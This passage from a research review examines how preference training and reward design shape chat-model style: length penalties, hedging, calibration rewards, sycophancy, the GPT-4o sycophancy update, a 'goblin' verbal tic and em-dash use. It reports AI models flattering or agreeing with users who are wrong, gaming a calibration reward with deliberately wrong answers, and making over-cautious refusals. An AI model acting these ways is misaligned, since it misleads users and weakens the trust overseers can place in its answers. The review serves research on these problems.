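Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a correction removes one way of earning undeserved reward and training shifts to another that correlates with it. Their explanation is that reward models give hedged answers lower scores and hedges add tokens, so a length penalty further increases the reward for dropping them.

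This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The trivia test requires only a best guess and a probability, which take few tokens under any penalty, so the model had not simply run out of room to reason. The team didn't test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers drove the change, or whether the model refused more questions, and it used only one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. An independent group tried the same kind of penalty on three other models and found a different side effect, over-cautious refusals, so a developer can't assume that the next bias to appear will be overconfidence.

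### Why tests on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal this

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on stored answers, checking that it still ranks better answers above worse ones and that its scores no longer rise with length. But the policy learns from answers it writes itself. Lamparth's team proved that no measurement on stored answers alone can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every stored answer is known.

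The proof constructs four cases that share the same test answers, reward model and correction, and differ only in the model that training starts from. Every test on the stored answers gives identical results in all four cases. After training, however, one policy has simply improved, one has improved but picked up a new bias, one has swapped one bias for another without improving, and one has got worse because the correction went too far.

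The starting model matters because the optimal policy multiplies its probabilities by exp(r/β), so training can only build on the combinations of traits that it already tends to write. In the simple setting of the proof, traits such as length and confidence follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing a weight w on length then changes the policy's average confidence by

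−w · cov(length, confidence) / β

The covariance measures how length and confidence vary together in the starting model's own answers. If its longer answers are more hedged, the covariance is negative and the correction makes the policy more confident. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence stays the same. In stored answers from other models, the covariance may differ in size or even have the opposite sign.

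Lamparth and colleagues also found the gap in a published method that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. They applied the method to five reward models and used each to choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Only the second figure matters for choosing an answer, because the candidates all respond to the same prompt. On school mathematics, one corrected reward model picked a right answer 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5% before the correction.

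### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth's team then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to establish that a correction had removed a bias without creating another. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, including Singhal's balanced data, Park's penalty and, in the new tests, Fein and Lamparth's own direction-removal method. Twelve reported better policies but did not check enough other traits. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. Where a work gave no margin of error, the team classified it by the direction of the change alone, so some of the five losses may be noise.

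Based on the proof, they recommend that developers run a short training with the corrected reward, or at least use it to pick the best of many sampled answers, and compare the outcome with what the uncorrected reward produces. The comparison should cover correctness as well as length, confidence and sycophancy. Sycophancy is included because it is linked to length. Across eight models, answers that sided with a user whom Reddit readers had judged at fault were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't.

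The developer should repeat this with at least two starting models from different families, and report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction. If a correction halves every score, the ranking of answers stays the same, but exp(r/β) changes as if β had doubled, so the policy learns less from the reward. If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction to see whether it was too strong or had removed something useful. A correction that passes all these checks may still have shifted the bias to a trait nobody measured.

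GR³ hasn't yet had this kind of test. Li's chat results come from two benchmarks that score answers as a whole and don't measure stated confidence. The multiplied reward gives some reason for optimism, because a poor answer gets little credit for being short. But a confident wrong answer that the reward model scores highly would still gain from brevity, just as a good one does. Running Lamparth's trivia test on a model before and after GR³ training would show whether that happens.

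## Where do hedging, politeness and flattery come from?

A length penalty can make a model sound too sure of itself, but models hedge little even without one. Hedging is wording that limits how certain a statement sounds, such as "may" or "I think". In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was of limited use to a reader in judging whether an answer was right, because 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2% of unhedged ones. When a question left out a necessary detail, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap.

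Readers take an unhedged answer as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, such as "I'm certain it's", or plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

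### Evidence that raters dislike hedges

Zhou's team traced the shortage of hedges to preference training. When asked to state their certainty, the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than confidence, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. In the public preference datasets behind an open reward model, the team found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of strong confidence were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seem to have disliked hedging without favoring strong confidence.

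This is a small effect, with hedges only about 12% more common in rejected texts. The reward model's scores differed far more. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain openings an average of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the reward model scored phrases like "I think it's" with no city after them.

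Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some complete answers and compared the scores from five reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models favoured the version with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

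Fein's team then removed the direction that represents uncertainty from the reward models' activations, as they had done for verbosity. After the edit, each reward model scored the direct wording higher on questions where it could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and the hedged wording higher where it couldn't. The edit didn't lower average accuracy on RewardBench 2. The reward models evidently had some information about when doubt was justified, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

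Votes on Chatbot Arena lean the same way, though only slightly. For *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark which answer in each of 10,000 pairs showed more of a given trait, then compared the marks with the votes. Their measure runs from −1 (voters consistently reject the trait) to 1 (voters consistently choose it). Confident statements scored 0.10, and admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. Structured formatting, the trait voters favoured most, scored only 0.17.

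### A dataset where hedged answers won

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite in VLFeedback, a dataset of answers to questions about images. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, rated the answers. The team kept only pairs of answers whose word counts differed by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794).

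DPO on pairs from this dataset increased hedging in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that answers questions about images. The model produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and on one of the three test sets, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. The counts are not adjusted for answer length, so longer answers may explain part of the increase.

Liang's team also edited 96 answers without changing what they said about the image, for example by turning "there is" into "there appears to be". Three newer judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, all scored the edited versions slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points. But the edits also added a stock opening and a filler sentence, so this experiment can't show that the hedges raised the scores.

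Several differences between the studies could explain why hedges lost in one and won in the other:

- **The task.** A question about a capital has one short answer, and "I'm not sure" suggests that the model doesn't know it. In a description of a photograph, "appears to be" is often simply accurate. The typical failure there is to describe objects that aren't in the picture, so a judge may treat cautious wording as the safer choice.
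- **The words counted.** Zhou's hedges include open admissions of doubt. Liang's list includes "suggesting" and "indicating", which often introduce an inference. This can't be the main reason for the result, because the ratio is still 1.44 without those two groups of words.
- **The judge and its instructions.** People provided most of Zhou's preferences and GPT-4V provided Liang's. But language models don't favour hedges in general. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, GPT-4o included, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. Instructions may matter more. The judge prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) asks whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness, and gives credit to an answer that makes mistakes but says precisely where it might be wrong.

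The task seems the most likely explanation, since similar judges penalized hedges in text and apparently favoured them for images. Researchers could test this by adding and removing hedges in both kinds of answer and having the same people and models rate every version.

Readers can't tell which claims are doubtful if a model has learned either to avoid hedges or to write "appears to be" everywhere. When Liang's team relabelled pairs of answers using a score for how well the image supported each one, the preferred and rejected answers had almost the same number of hedges (a ratio of 1.02).

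### Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

Ordinary RLVR gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, so a model has nothing to gain from admitting doubt. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues that changes this, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average result to someone who states their true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward can be

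R = c − (q − c)²

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its average reward is then

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.7, a model that states 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average, while one that states 100% scores 0.40. Because p² grows with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Giving the squared gap too much weight can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. If the gap counts double, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, even when the model honestly states 30%, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows experimentally that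 it can occur on practical datasets, and derives conditions under which a reward rules it out. The original formula avoids the problem because an honest answer earns p² on average, which is never below zero.

*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, but draws on the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its final answer. All these rewards need questions with known answers, and most of what people ask a chat model has none. They also train a numerical confidence score, whereas most users see only the wording. The wording can be trained too. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Eikema and colleagues found that models used hedging words inconsistently, and their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, made the hedges match the models' uncertainty more closely.

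### Politeness that keeps its distance

People also hedge to be polite. Linguists distinguish two kinds of politeness. Positive politeness builds rapport through compliments and shows of interest, as in "I love how you explained the scattering of light." Negative politeness uses hedges and indirect phrasing to avoid imposing on the listener, as in "You might perhaps consider a shorter introduction."

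Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) to write feedback on performances such as a friend's presentation. Each scenario gave the speaker's real opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and usually a goal of being informative, kind or both. Both people and models gave more compliments as the rating rose. People hedged less when they had good news, but the models kept using indirect, cautious phrasing even for performances they were supposed to admire, so a listener could take their praise as lukewarm.

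Raters nevertheless preferred the models' feedback in 66% of comparisons. The mix of politeness strategies hardly differed between preferred and rejected feedback, so this preference doesn't show that raters liked the hedges. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that some raters picked whichever answer sounded nicer.

They also suspect that training models to avoid harm led to the excess caution, but their results only partly fit this. In a separate multiple-choice task, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B already matched people's choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.73 for the post-trained version. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.66. Much of the models' politeness therefore comes from pretraining. The experiment in which models hedged their praise didn't include base models, so it can't show whether post-training added the hedging.

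Preferences for a polite tone also depend on the conversation. In PRISM, a dataset of about 8,000 conversations focused on controversial topics, Findeis and colleagues found that raters favoured more polite and less casual language. Chatbot Arena's voters, like PRISM's raters, preferred long and confident answers, but they did not share the preference for polite, less casual language.

### Agreement in preference data

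Suppose a user writes, "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea, right?" A model that replies "Exactly, well spotted!" is being sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user when it should correct them. The same reply would have been right if the user had said the sky is blue because air scatters blue light. Any measure of sycophancy must therefore account for whether the user's claim is true.

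*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, was the first detailed account of how human preferences might teach sycophancy. The team found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data. Claude 2 suggested features that might matter, such as whether an answer agrees with the user. GPT-4 marked which answers had each of 24 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature contributed to an answer being chosen. The team's explanation was that preference data can reward agreement, and that models trained on such data sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. However, the features for explicit and implicit agreement overlapped so much that the team warned against relying on the separate estimate for either.

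Newer reward models still have this weakness. Fein's team took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Editing the activations had worked for hedging, but here it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

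*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisits the human data with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is true. An LLM judge rates each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and a separate label records whether the claim is valid, invalid, contested or impossible to check. The grader agreed with the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

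| | Anthropic dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

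Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is right. They see this as evidence against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The results fit that conclusion in the Anthropic dialogues and in Community Alignment, which surveyed people in five countries to capture a range of values. They fit less well in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This may be because Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while the raters of the Anthropic dialogues only imagined being the user.

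Training could also amplify a weak preference for agreement, as it does with length. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both the Anthropic dialogues and Chatbot Arena. Even rewarding a model for agreeing with valid claims could teach it to agree in general if the data contains few cases where the user is wrong. The team didn't train a model on the three datasets, so it's unknown how far training would amplify the preference.

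### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product started with a change to the reward. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company noted that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly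 off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

This fits the Arena data, where people rating answers to their own questions sometimes favoured ones that wrongly agreed with them. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and its posts report no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so its explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

### Rubrics that reward support

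Sycophancy can also come from the instructions given to a judge, even without human ratings. Bhattacharjee's team started with 3,602 values that AI models had expressed in real conversations. They picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value. Its prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

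For each value, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps on a rubric that emphasized the value. A second run used a rubric that suppressed the value by favouring its opposite. The team then tested all 40 models on 3,328 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement.

The models trained on emphasized values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, 2.95 points more than the 36.93% for those trained on suppressed values. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the largest gap was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The average gap grew steadily during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500.

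The gap overstates how much emphasizing these values increased sycophancy, because the rubrics that suppressed them also reduced it. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so emphasis added about 2 points. The team had also chosen the values for their likely effect. When it tried 20 values at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can make a small model sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice. In principle, a developer can easily fix the cause by reading the rubric before training and removing any line that rewards leaving an error uncorrected.

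Information about the user had a larger effect than the rubrics, and it required no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and tested 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user seemed to be, not only to the extra text. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. All the profiles were synthetic, and the increase could well be smaller for real users with sparser profiles.

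### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used SFT to give five models a warmer and more empathetic tone. According to the summary of their 2025 preprint, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals, on tasks that included medical questions and conspiracy theories. The warm models were also more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

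General damage from fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and fine-tuning models to sound colder didn't cause a similar rise. The errors may have increased because warm conversations in the training data seldom contain blunt corrections, so a model that learns the tone also learns to avoid correcting people.

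Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that a considerate tone can be separated from independent judgment, and that common tests of sycophancy confuse the two. They had a language model rewrite replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. The rewrites used acknowledgment, hedging and positive phrasing to show more understanding of the poster's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten replies scored much higher on measures of "social sycophancy".

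In an experiment with 200 participants, rewriting Reddit users' replies to change their tone raised their quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. The rewrites did just as well among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy with the poster can't explain the result. Rewriting models' replies added only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already considerate. Some of raters' preference for agreeable answers may therefore be a preference for courtesy, which a model can show while still correcting a user's mistake.

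Asking a model to be courteous can still change its judgment. Isley's team described each conflict twice, once in the poster's own words and once from a neutral point of view, and measured how often the poster's version got a milder judgment. A score of 0.5 means the point of view made no difference. When the team told the models to be more receptive, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models instead wrote their judgment first and then revised the wording, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more considerate.

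This suggests a way to avoid the side effects that Ibrahim's team found, but Isley and colleagues changed only how the models produced their answers, without retraining them. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on pairs of blunt and considerate replies that give the same verdict, include many cases where the user is wrong, and measure whether the model still makes more errors.

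## How do developers set a model's style, and does it serve readers?

A developer who wants a considerate but frank model first has to write down what that means. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, including their style. OpenAI's Model Spec sets a default of clear, direct answers whose length suits the request, which the business running a product, or its user, can change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers character more than layout. Its guidance on tone is that Claude should put unwelcome truths tactfully without distorting them.

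Such a document has no effect on the model until the developer trains on it. Anthropic described one way to do this in 2024, called character training. Claude wrote user messages to which a trait such as curiosity was relevant, then wrote several answers to each message that showed the trait. It ranked the answers by how well they fit the character, and Anthropic trained a reward model on the rankings. The method resembles RLHF, except that the rankings are based on a written description instead of raters' taste. The outcome therefore depends on how the ranking model interprets the description.

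A trained character can also vary with the topic. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

Developers can also describe the style in the system message. This takes effect at once and needs no training, but models tend to follow the message less reliably in long conversations. The same model can therefore write differently in different products. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more bold type and emoji in ChatGPT than through OpenAI's API, although the two may also have run different versions of the model.

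Developers leave some style choices to users and to the businesses that build on their models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a verbosity parameter to its programming interface, with the values low, medium and high. "Explain why the sky is blue" should get a few sentences at the low setting and several paragraphs at the high one. An explicit instruction, such as "at most 60 words", overrides the setting. ChatGPT users can instead choose a personality preset. At least one preset is more than a ready-made system message, because OpenAI trained it into the model.

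### How a reward for a nerdy tone spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Their use rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared.

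ChatGPT's "Nerdy" preset, whose system message described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The system message never mentioned goblins, so OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

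OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy system message was present, yet goblins also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. A system message is just more text for the model to read, and the same parameters produce the answers with and without it. Training that makes a word more probable in one context can easily make it more probable in others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which answers containing the tic can end up in the SFT data for later training. When it searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and other tic words such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

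OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy preset, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress these mentions, and published a command for users who want to restore them.

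OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, so it hasn't measured how much of the habit the reward caused. But the reward's scores match the spread of the words, which is much better evidence of a habit's origin than outsiders usually have. The case also shows a weakness of written style descriptions. "Playful use of language" is a reasonable request, but a grader can decide that a response meets it just because the response mentions a goblin.

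### The em dash, from complaint to change

The best-known stylistic habit of chat models is their use of the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. By 2025, many readers took it as a sign of machine-written text, and ChatGPT often kept using it even when users told it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions. This fixed the failure to follow an instruction but did not change ChatGPT's default style.

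Some models began using far fewer em dashes by default in 2026. Druck's *AI Tells* (2026), a study by the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared articles by several models with human articles from before ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. An update to the study (Graphite, *AI Tells*, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used them 99% less often than Opus 5 and far less often than people.

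Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, changed in the same way. Artificial Analysis compared it with its predecessor on AA-PersonalityBench, a test of how models communicate. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* says the test covers 30 judged personality traits, combined into 8 indexes, plus 21 measured characteristics, and doesn't score correctness. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), reports that each model answered the same 900 English questions with no system message. Fable 5.2's answers were 43% shorter than its predecessor's. The table shows the other results, with percentiles giving a model's rank among all those tested.

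| Measure | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per answer | 6.4 | about 0.05 |
| Giving the answer first (percentile) | 36 | 86 |
| Directness (percentile) | 60 | 86 |
| Informativeness index (percentile) | 96 | 47 |
| Information density (percentile) | 100 | 55 |

Em dashes fell by over 98% per word, so shorter answers account for little of the drop. Shorter answers do partly explain why the answers are less informative. But information density also fell sharply, when it should have risen if Anthropic had removed only padding. Fable 5.2 gives fewer details and resources and spends less time on fine differences between views.

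Fable 5.2 also seemed less natural, with an estimated 25% chance of being judged the more natural model in a direct comparison between the two. If the judges were language models, their usual preference for longer answers may explain part of this. However, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a company statement that Anthropic's own testers found the model communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models. Both findings may be right, since clarity and naturalness are different qualities.

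The brevity applies only to the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* calls the model very verbose because it generated 275 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 72.8 million. Much of that text is probably reasoning, since the model took almost four minutes to begin its answer at this setting.

Anthropic hasn't said which change in training removed the em dashes. The habit would have been easy to train away because a program can count dashes as reliably as bullet points, though no such program exists for naturalness. Developers could have used the count as a penalty in reinforcement learning or to filter SFT data.

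### Old habits go and new ones appear

Graphite's main measure is the number of "tells", which are words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as human writers do, and often enough to count. Opus 5 had 2,666 tells and Opus 5.5 has 2,548, only 4% fewer. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 does. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did. It also uses "this matters" 116 times as often as people do, and "rather than simply" 32 times as often.

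Other developers' models have their own habits. Druck found that statements about what things are not are 12 times as common in GPT-6 Astra's writing as in people's, and that intensifiers are 13 times as common in Gemini's. Astra used the best-known tells of AI writing 29% less often than human writers did. Developers apparently correct the tells that readers complain about.

Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports Graphite's score for how far each model's word frequencies differ from those of people. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, down from 0.064 for Opus 5, so Claude's overall vocabulary became more human even though its list of overused phrases hardly shrank. By the same measure, Astra was 8% further from human writing than GPT-5.6 Sol.

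Graphite sells marketing services and is interested in what makes an article look machine-made. Every model also got one fixed prompt that didn't ask it to write like a person or avoid known signs of machine writing, so the results describe only the models' defaults. These signs aren't necessarily faults. A reader may tire of "this matters" by the tenth article, but the phrase doesn't make a sentence hard to understand.

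### Are the answers hard to read?

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. The examples come from models in their study.

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Relative clause that leaves out "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" |
| Noun turned into a verb | "calendar it" |
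| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Long gap between related words | In "A cat who can always get up and away is", seven words separate "cat" from "is" |
| Rare sequence of words | "was verified red" |

The team collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from up to 14 models. Nine were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers, and five were small open models. The team compared the chats with film subtitles, the coding sessions with posts from a question-and-answer site, and the essays with 2,934 well-graded student essays. All nine recent models paired lifeless subjects with verbs for living things more often than people did, and used more rare word sequences. In conversation, most also used longer gaps, more stacked nouns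 and more clauses without "that".

Film subtitles are a poor match for a chat with an assistant because actors have to speak the lines. Clark and colleagues therefore added a second comparison, in which a program translated every sentence into Japanese and back. The meaning stays roughly the same, so if a construction disappears, the model could have said the same thing without it. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, while relative clauses with "that" became more common.

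Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so some of this change would also happen to human sentences. But the small Llama models' text differed little after translation, which suggests that the translation program alone doesn't produce the effect. The effects were also weaker in the essays, which the models wrote in a single turn.

The models differed a good deal. In the OLMo family, the difference between original and translated text was larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and larger still in the model trained to reason, which resembled the frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, though only eight of those differences exceeded the margin of error. Graphite's judge, Claude Opus 5, also scored Opus 5.5 37% lower than its predecessor for mannered prose, meaning metaphor and flourish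 in place of plain statement. That score was still about 1.6 times the human one.

### Is training to blame?

Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on mathematics, code and other tasks with a checkable answer. Constructions that are hard to understand tend to die out of human language, because people need to understand each other. But a verifier gives a correct answer full reward however it is worded, and if training also penalizes length, the model gains by saying more in fewer tokens. RLHF is a less likely cause, because it makes answers longer.

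To test part of this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct wording, and the reward included a penalty for length. Without the penalty, different runs ended with anywhere from 0% to 100% short wordings. With any penalty, and no KL term to hold the model near its starting point, the model used the short wording almost every time in every run. With the KL term, the shift was more gradual. People, by contrast, use both wordings and choose by context. For example, they are more likely to keep an optional "that" when what follows is hard to predict.

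The model also dropped "that" after similar phrases it hadn't been trained on, such as "sure". The training had little effect on unrelated constructions. Of the four that the team tested, only one changed, and only without the KL term.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar as well as the length of its answers and the confidence it states. It doesn't show that this happened to Claude or GPT. The experiment rewarded brevity directly, whereas the hypothesis is about pressure that arises while a model learns to solve problems. It also provides no evidence about lifeless subjects, which were among the clearest differences between models and people. The OLMo results fit the hypothesis better, but each stage of that training changed many things at once. A stronger test would train two copies of a model on verifiable problems, one with a length penalty and one without,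 and then count the same constructions in their ordinary chats.

### What happens when people read the text

Clark's team counted constructions but did not time readers, so the practical effect depends on how much these constructions slow people down. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) reports reading times for one of them. People took 490 milliseconds to read a verb when it directly followed the word it depended on and 528 when four words came between. The 38-millisecond difference is just above the study's 35-millisecond threshold, below which it treats differences as negligible. The time did not rise further at nine words. The type of clause varied along with the distance, so distance alone may not explain even this small slowdown.

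Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, estimated the effect on reading time for whole articles. They trained a model on eye-tracking records to predict how long people look at each word, then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles, keeping all the facts. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, and the predicted time per word rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds. But the rewrites were also about 15 words shorter, so the predicted time for the whole article fell slightly, from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds. The more a rewrite shortened its source, the more the predicted time per word tended to rise.

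The words in the rewrites were also easier to predict from the preceding text, which seems to contradict Clark's finding of rare word sequences. But Clark's measure covers sequences of only two or three words, while Cekini's uses all the preceding text, and rewriting a news story is a different task from a long chat.

sciencenews.dk's *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* reports an eye-tracking study of people reading literary texts and Microsoft Copilot's imitations of their authors. Readers' eyes rested for less time on each point in the imitations, which had shorter sentences and fewer long words. They seemed to find the imitations less demanding, or to skim them. But papers submitted to the journal *Organization Science* have become harder to read, according to a task force at the journal quoted in Newport's *Easy is Overrated*. Between January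 2021 and January 2026, their reading-ease score fell by 1.28 standard deviations, while the share written with minimal AI dropped from nearly all to about 30%. The journal can't separate the effect of AI from a change in who submits papers, and researchers may ask a model for difficult academic prose.

A typical answer from a recent model probably takes an ordinary reader little extra time to read. The complaint is stronger for long working conversations, where the constructions were most common and a reader who misunderstands a sentence about a bug may act on the mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how well readers understand those conversations.
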